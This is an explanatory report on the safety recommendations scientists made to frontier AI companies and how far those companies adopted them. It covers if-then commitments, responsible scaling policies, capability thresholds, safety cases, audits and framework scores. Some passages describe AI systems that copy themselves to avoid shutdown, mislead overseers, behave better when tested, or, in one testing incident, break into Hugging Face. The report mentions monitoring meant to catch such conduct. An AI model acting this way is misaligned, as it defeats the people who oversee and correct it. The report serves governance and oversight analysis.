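# How far AI companies adopted the if-then commitments and outside scrutiny that scientists recommended

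## What did scientists ask AI companies to do?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, a number of prominent AI researchers have warned that these models could help people kill on a large scale or could escape human control. Groups of these researchers have published recommendations for companies and governments. The best known is "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a consensus paper by 25 scientists and policy scholars, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. A first version went online in October 2023, and *Science* published the final one on 20 May 2024, a day before the second AI Safety Summit opened in Seoul.

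The first version of *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) described several routes to disaster. Terrorists or criminals could use a capable model to break into computer systems or make a pandemic pathogen. A developer could train a system that pursues unintended goals, since no one knows how to align AI behaviour reliably with complex values. Such a system might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers to avoid shutdown. Disaster could also happen without any plot, if companies, governments and armies handed decisions to AI systems one at a time because those that kept paying humans to check the systems would lose to rivals. The paper said the result could be mass loss of life or even human extinction. It acknowledged that the systems of 2023 had limited autonomy, and it gave no probabilities for these forecasts.

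The *Science* paper argues that a company that spends heavily on safety may fall behind rivals that do not, so each company has a reason to cut corners, much as a factory saves money by letting its waste into the river. The paper therefore addresses most of its requests to governments and only two directly to companies. The University of Oxford's press release on the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, can obscure this division. It quotes co-author Philip Torr on recommendations for "what companies and governments should commit to do", but lists only recommendations to governments.

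### What the companies themselves should do

An if-then commitment is a company's advance promise to take a specific safety measure if someone finds a specific dangerous capability in its model. For example, a company might promise that if its model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it will keep the model from the public until outside experts have failed to break its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues asked major AI companies to "promptly" lay out commitments that were "detailed and independently scrutinized".

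The "if" half of such a promise needs a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards. A company might set one at the point where a model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. The paper doesn't list thresholds for companies, but its passage on what regulators should test for names self-replication, hacking and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible as the capabilities that worried the authors.

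The request is short, and it leaves a good deal open:

- The authors did not say what the "then" should be. A halt to training would qualify, and so would better filters on the model's answers. (An open letter of March 2023 had demanded a six-month pause outright.)
- They did not say who should do the scrutinising, or with what access.
- "Scrutinized" could mean that outsiders read the policy and judge whether it is any good, or that they check whether the company keeps to it. A company could pass either check and fail the other.

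The commitments were meant to "bridge the time" until regulation was in place (or "complete", in the *Science* version). A company that offers them as a replacement for law has not done what the scientists asked.

The other direct request was that major tech companies and public funders put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. A company with a budget of $3 billion would spend $1 billion on these. The authors loosely called this share "comparable" to spending on capabilities, though safety would get only half as much if the other two thirds all went to capabilities. The request was still for a large shift. By the estimate in the University of Oxford release, only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety.

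Other scientists made the same demand within days. In October 2023 Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the statement that the participants signed. They called on leading developers to commit to spending at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose signatories met in Beijing that March, repeated the figure. Both statements asked for spending on "safety",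 whereas the paper by Bengio and colleagues had also included "ethical use", so a company could more easily count work on problems such as biased outputs towards the paper's target than towards the IDAIS target.

### Who has to prove what

A test can show that a model is dangerous, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because the testers may have missed something. The *Science* version therefore concluded that developers should carry the burden of proof and meet it with safety cases, as aircraft makers do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risk within stated limits in a stated setting. The developer of a coding assistant for a bank might argue that the assistant cannot move money, support each step of the argument with test results, and list the changes to the bank's systems that would invalidate it.

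This request applies to both developers and governments. Developers write the safety case, but governments have to demand it, decide how much risk is acceptable and have someone competent judge the result. The University of Oxford release accordingly lists safety cases among the things governments should require. A company that voluntarily publishes a safety case has done the developer's part. If it also set the risk limit and judged the case itself, the burden of proof has hardly shifted.

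The dialogue statements are stricter on this point than the paper. At Ditchley, the signatories wanted developers to show, "to regulators' satisfaction", that their systems would not cross certain red lines. Developers would have to show this before release and, for the most advanced models, also during training. Russell said in the Center for Human-Compatible AI announcement that if developers "cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems".

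The IDAIS statement, which the scientists drew up in Beijing, set out red lines for AI. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of this. The statement made developers responsible for showing, through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their models would not cross these lines.

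These red lines differ from capability thresholds, although Bengio and colleagues use the term "red-line capabilities" in their request for if-then commitments. An if-then commitment lets a company proceed once it has put the promised safeguards in place, whereas the Beijing list is a set of prohibitions. For instance, the signatories objected to a system being *able* to carry out cyberattacks. Read literally, a model with that ability would cross the line however well its developer guarded it, even if the safeguards satisfied the *Science* paper.

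The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, combined the two ideas. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to provide a "high-confidence safety case", defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. States could forbid further training or release until independent experts had approved the safety case. The signatories presented this as building on the "existing patchwork of voluntary commitments such as responsible scaling policies". Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023.

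The scientists themselves said that nobody yet had the science to control such systems, so the Venice standard was probably too demanding for any developer to meet in 2024, and the scientists may have intended that.

### Access for outsiders and the power to halt

White-box access means access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers to prompts. Those internal workings include its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values computed while it produces an answer). An evaluator can use this access to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better for that reason.

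In the final paper, the scientists asked regulators to require frontier developers to admit external auditors on site, with white-box access and the ability to retrain the model, from the start of its development. The Ditchley signatories had asked governments to require independent audits of both model safety and information security. The Venice signatories wanted auditors to examine the company as well as the model, with "sufficient access to developers' staff, systems and records" to verify the developer's claims. Access to staff and records might let an auditor find out whether the company ran the tests it reported, which the auditor cannot learn by only querying the model.

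In these texts, the power to halt also belongs to the state. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, for exceptionally capable future systems, governments must be prepared to license development, pause it in response to worrying capabilities, mandate access controls, and require security that can withstand state-level hackers. The Ditchley signatories went further and wanted red lines that, if crossed, would oblige the operator to immediately shut down a system and all its copies. Bengio and colleagues never asked companies to promise to stop on their own, though a company may include such a promise in its if-then commitments, and it would fit their spirit.

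### What changed before publication in *Science*

Between October 2023 and May 2024 the authors left both requests to companies almost untouched and made those to governments much heavier.

- Safety cases are new. The first version does not mention them.
- In the first version regulators "need access to advanced AI systems before deployment". In the final one outside auditors get in at the start of development, and they see the model's internals.
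- "Pause development" became halting both development and deployment. The authors added that governments should be ready to restrict the autonomy of such systems in key roles in society.
- The first version has safety standards that depend on a model's capabilities. In the final one, as the University of Oxford summarises it, policies trigger automatically: strict rules take effect if AI reaches certain milestones, and relax if progress slows.
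- The authors now asked for far more money for oversight bodies. The press release contrasts the $10 million annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute with the $6.7 billion of the US Food and Drug Administration.

The automatic triggers are probably one source of the confusion about whom the recommendations were meant for. They have the same if-then form as the company commitments, but legislators would write them, and a company could not revise them when they became inconvenient. Unlike the first version, the later version also recommends that regulators draw on the best company commitments when they write standards for everyone.

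### The dialogues of 2025 and 2026

At a later dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories asserted that some existing AI systems already showed both the ability and the propensity to undermine their creators' control. Earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) summarises the text as calling for "safety assurance from frontier AI developers". The organisers write on the IDAIS website that safety evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring should be mandatory before and after release.

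The fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, was about AI-enabled attacks. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a Chinese notice with the full English statement attached, contains the series' clearest verdict on voluntary promises. The signatories said that governments and developers should jointly set thresholds for cyber capabilities that trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay, and that they should do so "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". This is the if-then commitment of 2023, except that the company would no longer write it alone. The signatories also asked developers for measures such as identity checks on users of the models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities, and early access for vetted defenders so that they could repair weaknesses before a wider release.

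Some people from the industry signed these statements. According to the IDAIS site, they include the chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research, who signed the Beijing statement, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. The Beijing and Venice statements do not commit any of the signatories' employers to anything.

A company can publish if-then commitments and move its research budget without anyone's permission. Where the scientists recommended a legal duty that does not exist, the most a company can do is act as if it were bound by one, for instance by admitting auditors under a contract it is free not to renew. That has value, but the scientists asked for a rule that would also bind less willing competitors.

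| Request | Who has to act | Wording | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | Companies | "specific safety measures they will take if specific red-line capabilities are found" | Bengio and colleagues; kept in *Science* |
| Outside scrutiny of those commitments | Companies; no scrutineer named | "detailed and independently scrutinized" | Bengio and colleagues; kept in *Science* |
| A third of AI research spending | Companies and public funders | "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" | Bengio and colleagues; similar at Ditchley and in Beijing |
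| Proof of safety | Developers supply it; governments require and judge it | "high-confidence safety case" | IDAIS, Venice; safety cases also in *Science* |
| Proof that red lines will hold | Developers, to regulators | "The onus should be on developers" | IDAIS, Beijing; similar at Ditchley |
| Access for outside auditors | Governments require it; developers grant it | "sufficient access to developers' staff, systems and records" | IDAIS, Venice; white-box access in *Science* |
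| Power to halt development | Governments | "pause development in response to worrying capabilities" | Bengio and colleagues; extended to deployment in *Science* |
| Security against state-level hackers | Governments require it; developers build it | "information security measures robust to state-level hackers" | Bengio and colleagues; kept in *Science* |
| Cyber thresholds that delay release | Governments and developers jointly | "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" | Tsinghua University, London statement |

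## How does an if-then commitment work inside a company's policy?

A company writes its if-then commitments into a safety framework, its published policy for managing catastrophic risk from its models. The usual design comes from ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR. Its September 2023 guide, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, asks a company to settle which capabilities its current protections could not handle, which protections matter most, how it will test for those capabilities, what it will do if they appear before it is ready, and how others can tell whether it keeps its commitments.

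METR illustrated the idea with an example about biological weapons. If a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would need safeguards that stop every user, including the developer's own staff, from getting that help. It would also need security good enough to prevent theft of the model's weights. Without the safeguards, the developer would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. Without the security, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing models of this kind until its security improved. With both, it could keep offering the model, which would probably also be useful for medical research.

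Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all follow this outline, though they differ a lot in how firmly they tie capabilities to safeguards.

### The versions in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026. It still seems to be current, because Zinner's newsletter article of 12 November, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), treats it as the policy in force.

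Anthropic has since made other voluntary promises. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic hopes to "formalize over time" voluntary steps like this one, so they are probably not yet part of its policy.

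The latest full text of OpenAI's thresholds is the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November. Its *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still measures the company's new model, Astra, against the existing framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes how the company handles risk from training to release.

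For Google DeepMind, the thresholds given here are those of the framework's third version, from September 2025. Any later revision may have changed them.

### From a threat to a threshold

A company first chooses which threats to track, and its if-then commitments apply only to those threats. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind tracks similar threats and adds harmful manipulation of people. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research.

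Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, although scientists who met in London in April 2026 asked for such thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed cyber operations for "ongoing assessment" but set no threshold, because the company was unsure what safeguards the capability would need and because defenders might use the same skills. Version 3.4 has no entry for cyberattack.

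The company then has to decide how much capability is too much. Most thresholds specify who gets help from the model, what it helps them do, and what that help is compared with. Anthropic's lower biological threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Its higher one concerns a well-funded team that could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few hundred specialists. The baseline for that comparison is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might find a small improvement every time and never reach the threshold.

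OpenAI has two levels for each threat, High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table summarizes the main thresholds and their safeguards.

| Threat | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | **If** a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons, **then** filters, access controls and security at the company's existing "ASL-3" level or better. **If** it can replace scarce world-class experts, **then** similar protections over more kinds of use. | **High:** meaningful help for novices in making known threats; safeguards before release. **Critical:** help for experts in making dangerous new threats, or doing the whole job unaided; safeguards during development too. | **If** a model helps actors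 with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, **then** a safety case before release and tighter security for the weights. |
| Cyberattack | No threshold. | **High:** automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws; safeguards before release. **Critical**, in OpenAI's summary: finds and exploits unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step"; safeguards during development too. | **If** a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, **then** as above. |
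| AI-automated research or loss of control | **If** models can replace all the company's researchers, or AI brings "double the rate of progress", **then** logging of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review. **If** AI systems could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results, **then** a published account of their abilities, behaviour and monitoring. | **High:** as useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher; tighter security. **Critical:** fully automated AI research; safeguards during development too. | **If** AI speeds up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or can replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, **then** the strictest security for the weights and a safety case. |

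### Tests and margins

A company that waits until a model is finished to test it may discover that it has already built something it cannot protect. It therefore needs to test at intervals during development, with enough margin that the model does not become dangerous before the next test.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model needed full testing if it had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested model, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had built up. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both quadruples it.

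Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed its tests should stay below the threshold even if the company scaled it up six times. Since Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase, the next test would come before the model reached the threshold. But in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict whether a model would stay within it. It replaced the number with a requirement that staff argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, which better reflects the state of the science but is much harder for anyone else to check. In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It had completed its latest round three days late and thought that the short deadline led to rushed work.

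Version 3.4 replaces the testing interval with a reporting one. Anthropic promises a Risk Report, a published assessment of the risks from its models and of its safeguards, every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis in two cases:

- It releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has analysed. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

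The company writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's framework pairs automated tests, which use few enough resources to repeat often, with slower investigations by experts. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests with an alert level below the critical one. Both keep the idea of a margin, but the companies themselves choose how wide it is.

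### Safeguards and who decides on them

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that crossed a threshold had to meet a named standard. For example, a model that crossed the lower biological threshold needed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards for both deployment and security. "AI Safety Level" is Anthropic's term for a set of protections.

Anthropic loosened this link when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. For each threshold, the policy now states both what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are similar for the lower biological threshold but very different for the higher ones. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their weights to roughly "SL4", a level on the research institute RAND's scale that is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Its own plan is to extend protections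 at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to such weapons. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to the industry-wide measures unilaterally, because a developer that held back alone might only let less careful rivals take the lead.

That argument may be right, but accepting it changes the kind of promise a company makes. The scientists asked companies to state the measures they "will take". For its higher thresholds, Anthropic has published the measures it believes safety requires but has committed to only some of them.

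Some of Anthropic's plans are still quite concrete. One was to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that would outperform all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, and it describes such goals as public targets and "not hard commitments".

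OpenAI recently added a safeguard that depends on a model's capability. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, the company introduced monitoring that samples a model's internal activations at every token, or fragment of text. According to Constantin, the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI now requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for every model at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor. The Preparedness Framework would be better if the rewritten version included a rule this specific.

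All three companies keep the final decision in-house. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to protect the company's public mission. The decision needs the approval of the board and the Trust only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

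At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leadership, and a committee of the board oversees the process. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. It is therefore unclear how much has changed among the staff who do the underlying work. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies review the safety case.

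METR's design calls for a halt if the safeguards are not ready. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to promptly reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. In version 3.4, it promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has a clear lead.

### An example: from test result to safeguard

Version 2.2 is no longer in force, but it describes every step from test to safeguard, and its lower biological threshold is worded almost the same as the current one. Anthropic called that threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model and test scores in this example are imaginary.

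1. Anthropic trains a model with five times the effective compute of the last one that it tested in full. Five is more than four, so the new model needs comprehensive testing.
2. Staff recruit 40 science graduates and ask each of them to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. Half have only the internet. The others also have the model, in a version that does not refuse. Biologists mark the plans, and the average score is 25% without the model and 50% with it.
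3. Staff now have to decide whether the model is safely below the threshold. The policy has no pass mark. A doubled score could mean that the model "significantly" helps, or it could mean that bad plans became mediocre ones. Anthropic had a rule for such doubt: if it could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.
4. The ASL-3 standards therefore apply. The safeguards must stand up to persistent attempts at misuse, and the weights need strong protection against thieves who do not work for a state.
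5. While engineers put the protections in place, staff test the model against the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme. If the model is clear of that one and the protections meet the standard, Anthropic may release it.

Anthropic's plans from October 2024 illustrate step 4. Suppose a user asks the model how to grow the pathogen. A classifier, a separate model that scores text for danger, reads the request and then the answer as the model writes it, and can cut the answer off. A slower system reviews conversations afterwards, using a model that needs little compute to flag suspicious ones for a stronger model to examine. If someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic retrains the classifiers against it. A vetted vaccine researcher can apply for looser filters. An employee who wants access to the model's weights needs a colleague's approval and a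 hardware key, and gets access only for a limited time.

The ASL-3 standard deliberately excludes theft by state hackers and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasons that the danger at this threshold comes from many people getting an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on everything than through theft.

Under version 3.4, the same test result would lead to much the same protections, because Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on ASL-3. But the rule in step 3 is gone. Instead, the company commits to discussing in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. It also expects to be able to make a "strong argument" that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. The old rule put the burden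 of proof on the company whenever the evidence was unclear, as the scientists had recommended.

### A failed test is weak evidence

The scientists wanted safety cases because a test that finds no dangerous ability is only weak evidence that a model is safe. This problem affects every threshold in the table. Even if the testers miss nothing, someone might later unlock the ability with better tools or more training.

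Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated a model's abilities was low. Models may also come to recognise tests and behave differently in them, as Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 of its policy.

The problem gets worse as models improve. If a model fails the easy parts of a task, its developer can be fairly confident that it cannot do the whole task. Once the model passes every easy test, the developer loses that evidence and must rely on harder tests, which take longer and involve more judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended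 on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, much as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

Acting early like this seems the best answer available, though it has drawbacks. METR warned in 2023 that tests might miss early signs of danger or constantly raise false alarms. A company that assumes a model has crossed the threshold whenever it is unsure will pay for safeguards that some of its models do not need, and under competitive pressure it may start to assume that uncertain cases are below the threshold.

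Safeguards that depend on a model's estimated capability can fail when the company underestimates the model. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### Words need a number

A company can't measure "significantly help" directly, so it has to choose a proxy, such as the scores of the imaginary graduates, and decide which result meets the threshold. The proxy may be poor, because people who write better plans may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. The company dropped this approach in October 2024, saying that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These reasons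 are fair, but a company that picks the test after building the model has more room to pick a convenient one.

The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to word a commitment precisely. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to the pace of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers, which differ because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. Version 3.4 addressed the case where progress is steady but would have slowed down without AI's help. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because it wanted to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

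The current proxy requires double the normal rate of progress, which means two years of gains in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate then means a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year, and an 18-fold gain would fall far short. Two other conditions must also hold, and no benchmark can settle them. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or hardware, accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

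Even when the threshold was a number, experts disagreed about whether it had been crossed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR examined the unredacted report and, according to Zinner, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Both statements can be true, but they leave very different impressions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

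The wording also allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. This makes sense for an early warning, because by the time a faster trend appears in the data, the research behind it is over. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models. But an expectation is even harder to check than a test score, and Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts that outsiders would need to judge it, so METR could not publish them.

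## Which companies adopted such policies, and how specific are they?

On 21 May 2024, the day after *Science* published the scientists' paper, the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to publish safety frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three of the sixteen already had a detailed framework: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other thirteen included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Naver in South Korea, Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China.

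### What the companies promised in Seoul

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. It also promised to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples;
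- describe how it would keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if it could not;
- announce any later change of approach in public, with its reasons;
- explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to judge its risks, its framework and whether it keeps to that framework.

The promise about thresholds is close to the if-then commitment the scientists asked for. The text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The promise about outsiders is much weaker than the independent scrutiny the scientists wanted, since a company could keep it by writing that no outsiders are involved.

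In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". In the same release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The public could do this only if the companies published frameworks specific enough to judge.

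### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed later: 01.AI and Minimax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), recorded additions to its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, a few days before the French summit.

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework. Besides the first three, they are Amazon, Cohere, G42 (a company in the United Arab Emirates), Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Most seem to have met the February deadline, though xAI published only a draft by then and did not release a final version until August. Nvidia was the last to publish. An earlier version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows Nvidia without a framework after the other eleven had published theirs. By March 2025 METR (2025) was comparing all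 twelve, so Nvidia was at most a few weeks late.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a September preprint that traces every public version of these documents, still counts twelve developers.

According to a later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories never published a safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in the United Arab Emirates. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the British press release that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit. That summit probably put little pressure on companies that had not yet published a policy, because, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed, the rhetoric there focused more on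 AI's benefits than its risks.

The promise to publish a framework had no exception for companies that fell behind, and smaller developers such as Naver and Cohere kept it. It therefore covers all six companies, though some might reply that they have no risks of this kind to manage because the commitments apply only to "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

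Adoption is weakest in China. None of the three Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments has published a framework, although Zhipu's chief executive also signed the scientists' Beijing statement on red lines. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, never signed the Seoul commitments.

Chinese companies have instead made domestic commitments. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The companies pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix vulnerabilities. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which also mentions the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". The passages that Zhang and colleagues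 quote do not tie specific safeguards to specific capabilities, so these are not if-then commitments.

The closest Chinese equivalent is a model framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which are limits that can trigger restrictions on further development or release. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control in some detail, but it is meant as a non-binding example for developers to adopt.

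### How detailed are they?

The scientists asked for "detailed" if-then commitments, which at a minimum need a capability threshold as the "if". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. By this measure, nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have published the kind of policy that the scientists had in mind. Eleven frameworks cover the security of model weights, and nine say when or how often the company will run its tests. All twelve describe how the company may update the policy.

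This shows only that a topic appears in a policy. For example, xAI counts as having thresholds, but its framework describes them as thresholds the company "may utilize".

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked harder at the wording. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They took their standards from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and turned them into 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups:

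- finding risks, including ones nobody has listed yet;
- deciding how much risk is acceptable, and measuring it;
- reducing risk with safeguards;
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

They scored each of the 12 frameworks on every criterion, for a total of 780 scores. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it covers it partly, and 50% if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups of criteria, another did it for the governance group, and two more reviewed all the scores.

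The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, which falls between "barely acknowledged" and "partially addressed". The table lists these scores with METR's finding on thresholds and Zhu's count of versions. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

| Company | Capability thresholds (METR) | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) | Labelled versions by September 2026 (Zhu) |
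|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 2 |
| G42 | Yes | 24% | 1 |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | 4 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | 2 |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | 1 |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | 5 |
| Nvidia | No | 16% | 1 |
| Magic | Yes | 11% | 1 |
| Naver | No | 10% | 2 |
| Cohere | No | 8% | 1 |

Aviation has had decades to develop its rules, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a younger industry. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best-scoring practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. So companies could improve their frameworks a lot by using practices that already exist, although a promise that suits one company might not suit another. Some of the best scores also come from companies outside the leading group, which may find ambitious promises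 easy to make because they don't expect to have to act on them soon.

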